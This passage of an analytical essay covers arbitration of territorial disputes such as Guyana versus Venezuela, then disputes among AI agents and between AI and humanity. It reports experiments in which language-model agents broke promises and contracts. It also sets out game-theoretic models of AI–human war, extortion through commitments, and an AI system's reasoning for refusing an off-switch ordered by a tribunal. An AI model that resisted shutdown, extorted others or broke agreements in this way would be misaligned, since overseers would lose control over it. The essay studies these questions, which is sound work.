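Compliance rates also leave out what happened later. A measure of the immediate response alone would count Preah Vihear as a success, although Thailand and Cambodia have since fought again, and the Beagle Channel as a failure, although Argentina and Chile are at peace and Chile still has the islands. Prawer argues that most arbitrations and adjudications of territorial conflicts are better understood as managing a conflict than as resolving it.

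### Guyana and Venezuela

Venezuela claims Essequibo, a region that makes up about two-thirds of Guyana. An arbitral tribunal awarded most of it to Britain, then the colonial power, in 1899. According to *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899*, published by Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Venezuela respected the award for more than six decades, then declared it void in 1962, on the eve of Guyana's independence. Venezuela says the award was the product of a corrupt bargain among the arbitrators. Compliance would have appeared complete if measured in 1905, when the two sides signed an agreement accepting the marked boundary.

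Guyana asked the International Court in 2018 to confirm that the award was valid. Hearings ended on May 11, 2026. The court had not ruled as of early December, and the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that a final ruling was expected early in the new year.

Venezuela has already signaled that it might not accept an unfavorable judgment. *Essequibo* (Ruiz, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Guyana's president told the UN General Assembly that Venezuela must abide by the ruling, a day after Venezuela's president, Delcy Rodríguez, had urged talks. *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that Rodríguez rejected the court's role in the dispute in a November statement.

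The dispute has involved more valuable resources since Guyana became independent. ExxonMobil leads the development of large offshore oil fields, which World Oil's *Offshore oil dispute drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court* (2026) describes as central to the dispute. Venezuela's army is much larger than Guyana's, but an invading force would have to cross jungle with few roads and would probably face an American response. In 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly warned Venezuela against attacking Guyana, and in January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in Caracas.

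A ruling for Guyana would leave the land with the state that already holds it, so Venezuela could reject the judgment in public and still comply in practice by not invading. A ruling that the 1899 award was void would be harder to carry out. The court would still have to decide where the border lies, and any large transfer would require Guyana to give up land where its citizens live.

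## What changes when the disputants are AI agents

AI agents are programs that make decisions and act on them without step-by-step instructions. Most current agents rely on language models. Companies already use them to trade and negotiate under the laws of ordinary states, but more powerful systems might one day be subject to no court, and their disputes could be with each other or with humanity. A government that loses a verdict over land can keep its soldiers there. AI agents may instead dispute things that software can hold, such as digital money, and software can transfer these to the winner without the loser's help.

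### Agents that a court can reach

When two companies' agents disagree about a delivery, the dispute is between the companies. A court can order one of them to pay and a sheriff can seize its assets, so arbitration works as it does for any other commercial contract. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that nobody can sue the agent itself, and that each agent depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. That dependence helps enforcement because the court has somebody to hold liable.

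Xu would rather end it by letting agents own assets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. A program on the ledger, called a smart contract, can hold money in escrow and release it when certain conditions are met. Suppose one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work. The contract, which serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court, checks the proof and releases the payment.

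This works only when code can check the work. A proof can show that a computation ran correctly but not that a translation reads well, so the parties would still need a judge for many disputes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a blockchain for AI agents, proposes a tribunal whose sanctions include taking the stake an agent has deposited. The paper illustrates the design with an imagined cross-border payment, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

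### Letting language models choose their own institutions

Researchers have begun to test whether agents will use such institutions. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games in which players gain by cheating each other, and told each model to maximize its own points.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In one version, players could delegate their move to a mediator, a program with a published plan. Suppose the plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. When one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting, so neither gains by staying out. This mediator makes the move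 itself, so it is closer to an arbitrator than to the confidential mediator discussed earlier.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators' plans. In another version, they proposed and voted on contracts that required payments between players based on their moves. The averages below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

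| Version of the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No institution | 0.07 |
| New partners, with a record of past behavior | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Contracts also redistributed the gains. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common, both institutions produced almost full cooperation.

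Contracts did much worse in a simulated market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. An agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. From round 51 on, the experimenters added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

The honest agents earned a cumulative average of 1,209 with only messages and memories of past trades, 1,556 with a mediator that could carry out trades for both parties, and 1,130 with contracts. They earned the least with contracts because each trade needed several steps of drafting and signing, and they made fewer than a quarter as many trades. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, the players agreed on a single contract for a whole game. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

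The version closest to a court did even worse, at 852. A victim could pay 1 to file a complaint, which an adjudicator checked against the public record of trades. A guilty trader paid 5, of which the victim received 3. A trader who filed an invalid complaint paid a further fine of 2. A cheat who fails to deliver one unit gains at most about 3, so the fine should deter a calculating trader if victims complain more than three times in five. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints, so cheats rarely faced them. But the market with the adjudicator was already behind, at 206 against 318, in the first 50 rounds, before the experimenters had added any cheats.

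*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models keep promises to each other. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board on which every square required a colored chip, and each player lacked the other's color. They could promise to supply chips for some of each other's later moves. The six models broke 32 percent of these promises on average, with rates from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

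When the players negotiated a contract that software then turned into code, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. Contracts left in ordinary language, with another model judging which moves they covered, worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time with a coded contract, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with an ordinary-language contract. Wyse and colleagues found that the judge was accurate, but the players with ordinary-language contracts made too few further trades, often because they assumed the contract already covered what they needed.

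On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, contracts written in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not measurably raise the stronger player's. A strong agent might therefore decline to sign such a contract if it has the choice.

In all three experiments, the researchers' software did most of the work of a sheriff:

| Experiment | What the agents decided | What the software enforced |
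|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | The mediator's plan or the contract, and whether to use it | The mediator's moves and the payments between players |
| Ng and Shen | The mediator's rules, the contracts, and whether to complain | Mediated trades, penalties for breach, and fines |
| Wyse and colleagues | The terms of the contract | Transfers of chips or points, and a score of 0 for a player who could not supply promised chips |

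These agents were therefore like litigants in a state with a strong government. The market came closest to testing whether agents would comply by choice, since an agent could break a contract and pay a penalty of 6. Agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. None of the experiments let the loser of a ruling keep the prize and fight for it.

### Promises written in code

Two AI systems with no authority above them would have to enforce any settlement themselves. Each could hand its decision to a program that the other can read. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and war costs each side 0.2, as before. A's program checks whether B's program is identical. If it is, A's program takes 0.6 of the prize and leaves B with 0.4. Otherwise it fights.

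If B submits the same program, it gets 0.4. If it submits any other program, the result is a war worth 0.2 to B. A would likewise get 0.4 instead of 0.6 by changing its program, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes the general result that players who can commit in such ways can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

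Programs like these could also hold a rising power to a split it would later prefer to break, which ordinary bargaining could not do. But they work equally well for any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.8, so the systems still have to agree on one, and a tribunal might help by naming it.

Each side must also know that the published program is really in control. Xu describes chips that can certify cryptographically which program they are running. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, agents can learn about each other's commitments through a server that both trust. An outsider could therefore help by checking promises, without judging the dispute. But a certificate covers only the machine that issued it. A's certified program might give up the prize while A's other machines prepare an attack.

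### Escrow and its reach

Escrow takes the prize away from both sides before the verdict. Suppose A and B dispute a sum of digital money worth 1, and put it under the control of a program that will pay whichever side the tribunal names. In the earlier example, A would obey a verdict against it only if the penalty for defying it was at least 0.4. With escrow, A cannot refuse to pay, because it no longer holds the money.

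But A still has its army and could threaten B until B sends the money back. If force works as well against the new owner as it did against the old one, war is still worth 0.4 to A. Escrow therefore guarantees delivery but cannot stop the loser from forcing the winner to return the money.

No ledger controls a data center or a piece of land, so each side could deposit other assets as a bond, which it would lose by defying the verdict. To make both sides comply, A's bond would have to exceed 0.4 and B's 0.2. The bond can also go to the victim, whereas a defiant government's loss of reputation benefits nobody.

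The program that holds the bonds cannot detect whether A's machines have left the disputed site, so somebody has to report it. B could gain more than 0.4 from a false report, and both sides would have reason to bribe the witness. A must also own digital assets worth two-fifths of the prize that would keep their value during a war. If fighting would destroy the ledger or make its currency worthless, A has little to lose by defying the verdict.

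### Simulating the war

Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses AGIs (AI systems with broadly human abilities) and repeats Powell's objection that nothing binds the loser of a lottery to accept the result. If AI systems can bind themselves, they could use any lottery, or even simulate the war and give the prize to the simulated winner.

A simulation can help when the two sides disagree about the odds. In the earlier example, A put its chance of victory at 0.9 and B put A's chance at 0.4, so no tribunal with fixed odds suited both. If both trust a simulation to reproduce the true odds, each expects the simulated odds to match its own estimate. With a simulation cost of 0.02 each, A expects 0.88 from the simulation and 0.7 from war, while B expects 0.58 and 0.4, so both accept the simulation.

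It might be better still for the simulation to report the odds instead of a winner. If both sides learned that A's chance of winning was 0.6, they could agree on a division that neither would gain by breaking.

Adjudication needs accurate data about each side's forces, which is hard to get because each side would gain by exaggerating. Inspectors could check, but a side that relies on surprise, as Japan did in 1904, might not let them in. A trusted machine could keep the data secret and release only the odds. But even the odds reveal some information, and a side that suspects its rival overestimates it may refuse to take part.

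### Making threats less destructive

Another approach still lets threats settle the dispute but reduces the damage when they are carried out. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent withdraws from a market. Bob could give the agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

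Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build such agents from language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. Instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a procedure in which the model spots the threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original.

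The procedure also changed the model's other behavior the least. But it can protect Bob only if Alice believes that the agent has the surrogate goal. It also applies only to threats meant to extract a concession, because an attacker who wants to seize a data center or disable a rival's defenses gains nothing by burning money.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the game of chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but would never choose to.

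The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to act on the result. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to it, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

| | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
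| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives don't change and they should write down whatever they would have done. Neither player does worse than before in any case. They don't have to agree on who would have backed down, whereas two sides choosing a tribunal have to agree roughly on who would win the war.

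The same method fails in the earlier dispute over an island, in which both sides feared war. When one side insisted and the other yielded, they got 1 and 0. The whole island was already in use, so neither payoff could rise without the other falling, and both have to stay the same. But if a rule that multiplies a side's payoffs and adds a constant leaves both 1 and 0 unchanged, it leaves all of that side's payoffs unchanged, including the payoff from war.

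Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside investor can overcome this in nearly every game except those in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In the island dispute, the two sides' payoffs total −0.4 in a war and 1 in peace. Suppose an investor pays each side 0.35 in advance. In return, they agree that if both insist, they will not fight but will give the investor the island, plus 0.1 from A and 0.3 from B. Each side is then exactly 0.35 better off than it would have been without the deal, whatever happens. If the chance that both insist is 52 percent, as calculated earlier, the investor expects to receive about 0.73 for the 0.7 it paid.

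The investor must trust the two sides not to arrange in advance for one of them to yield. The scheme would also need someone to make two armed powers hand over an island. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead relies on inspectable programs that replace an inefficient result, such as a war, with one that is better for both sides. But all these schemes assume that the parties can bind themselves.

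### Reasons for doubt

The ability to make binding commitments can itself cause wars. In the island dispute, if A commits itself to insist and B learns of this before acting, B does best by yielding. B can do the same to A, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, they fight. Researchers call this a commitment race. Faster machines leave each side less time to learn of the other's commitment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for messages that arrive late.

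A powerful system could use the same ability against a tribunal. With war costs of 0.2, A could publish a program that fights unless the tribunal awards it at least 0.75 of the prize. B would rather have 0.25 than a war worth 0.2, so it would press the judges to give way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists extortion and rigid or mistaken commitments among the dangers when many AI agents interact. One remedy it suggests is limiting agents' power to commit themselves, but that would also make it harder for them to bind themselves to a verdict.

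Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. Some of the argument also applies to rival AI systems. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of victory, AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and there has never been a war between them to learn from. Two AI systems might understand each other better than humans understand either, especially if they can exchange code. But the code of a trained model is mostly billions of numbers, from which it may be hard to predict how the model would fight.

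Goldstein expects AI power to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, partly because AI systems can help improve AI systems. As noted earlier, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, a state will attack rather than let its rival's chance of victory rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the rival gains two points a month, the state would rather attack now than wait more than about a year for an unenforced verdict. Guyana's case against Venezuela has taken eight years. AI judges could work much faster, but their verdicts would still have to bind a party that was growing stronger, whether it had won or lost.

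Some awards would speed up the growth. If the prize is computing hardware, the winner can use it to become more powerful. A tribunal could divide the hardware to match the parties' current strength, but their use of it could then change their relative strength, so the division would no longer match.

### AI against humanity

Goldstein argues that a conflict between AI systems and humans would lack focal points. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians because both sides have them. An AI system may have neither, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

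Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. An adjudicator that both sides accept could make each more confident that the other will hold back by announcing rules in advance. Goldstein mentions a similar idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing price lists for military actions. A list might match each human city with a particular group of computers.

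A dispute over an off-switch would be harder to settle. Suppose an AI system has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and a tribunal orders it to accept a switch that cuts its chance to 0.1, in exchange for half of the disputed resources. With war costs of 0.2, fighting is worth 0.4 to the AI system before the switch and −0.1 afterwards, so humans could then take back the resources without a fight. The AI system should therefore refuse unless somebody can enforce humanity's side of the award.

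Goldstein sets aside AI systems far more powerful than humans, because the costs of war fall as one side becomes dominant. An AI system certain to win a war at a cost of 0.01 would not go to court if a hearing cost 0.02, even if the judges were certain to rule in its favor.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. They describe humanity and an AI system as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Without these rights, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. The rights would let both sides profit from trade, and they would lose that profit if they went to war.

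As with the merchants, the threat of losing future trade deters an attack only if the trade is worth more than the attack would gain. With the same discounting as before, trade must be worth more than about 0.044 in every future period to outweigh a gain of 0.4. If AI systems later learn to do nearly everything they once paid humans to do, and trade falls to 0.02 per period, its total value is only 0.18, which is too little to prevent an attack. The proposal is therefore strongest while each side still needs the other.

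The rights also depend on who enforces them. As long as human governments are stronger, an AI system that wins a judgment against a company can rely on the sheriff to enforce it. If it wins against the government, enforcement depends on the government choosing to obey. Governments often do so for their own citizens, partly because voters and officials would object if they didn't. Fewer people would object on behalf of an AI system without a vote, which gives some support to Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems might become citizens of democratic states.

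If AI systems become stronger than governments, courts could no longer seize their property, and they would obey a verdict against them only when peace was worth more to them than fighting. In a war between all humans and all AI systems, there would also be no neutral outsiders to punish the side that defied the ruling.

But neither side has to be united. Goldstein suggests that it would be harder for AI systems to act together if their designs varied widely. Systems that depended on income earned under human law might then help enforce a verdict against another AI system, for the same reason that states might punish a neighbor that defies a court they expect to need. They would have to act before the defiant system became too strong for all of them to defeat together.
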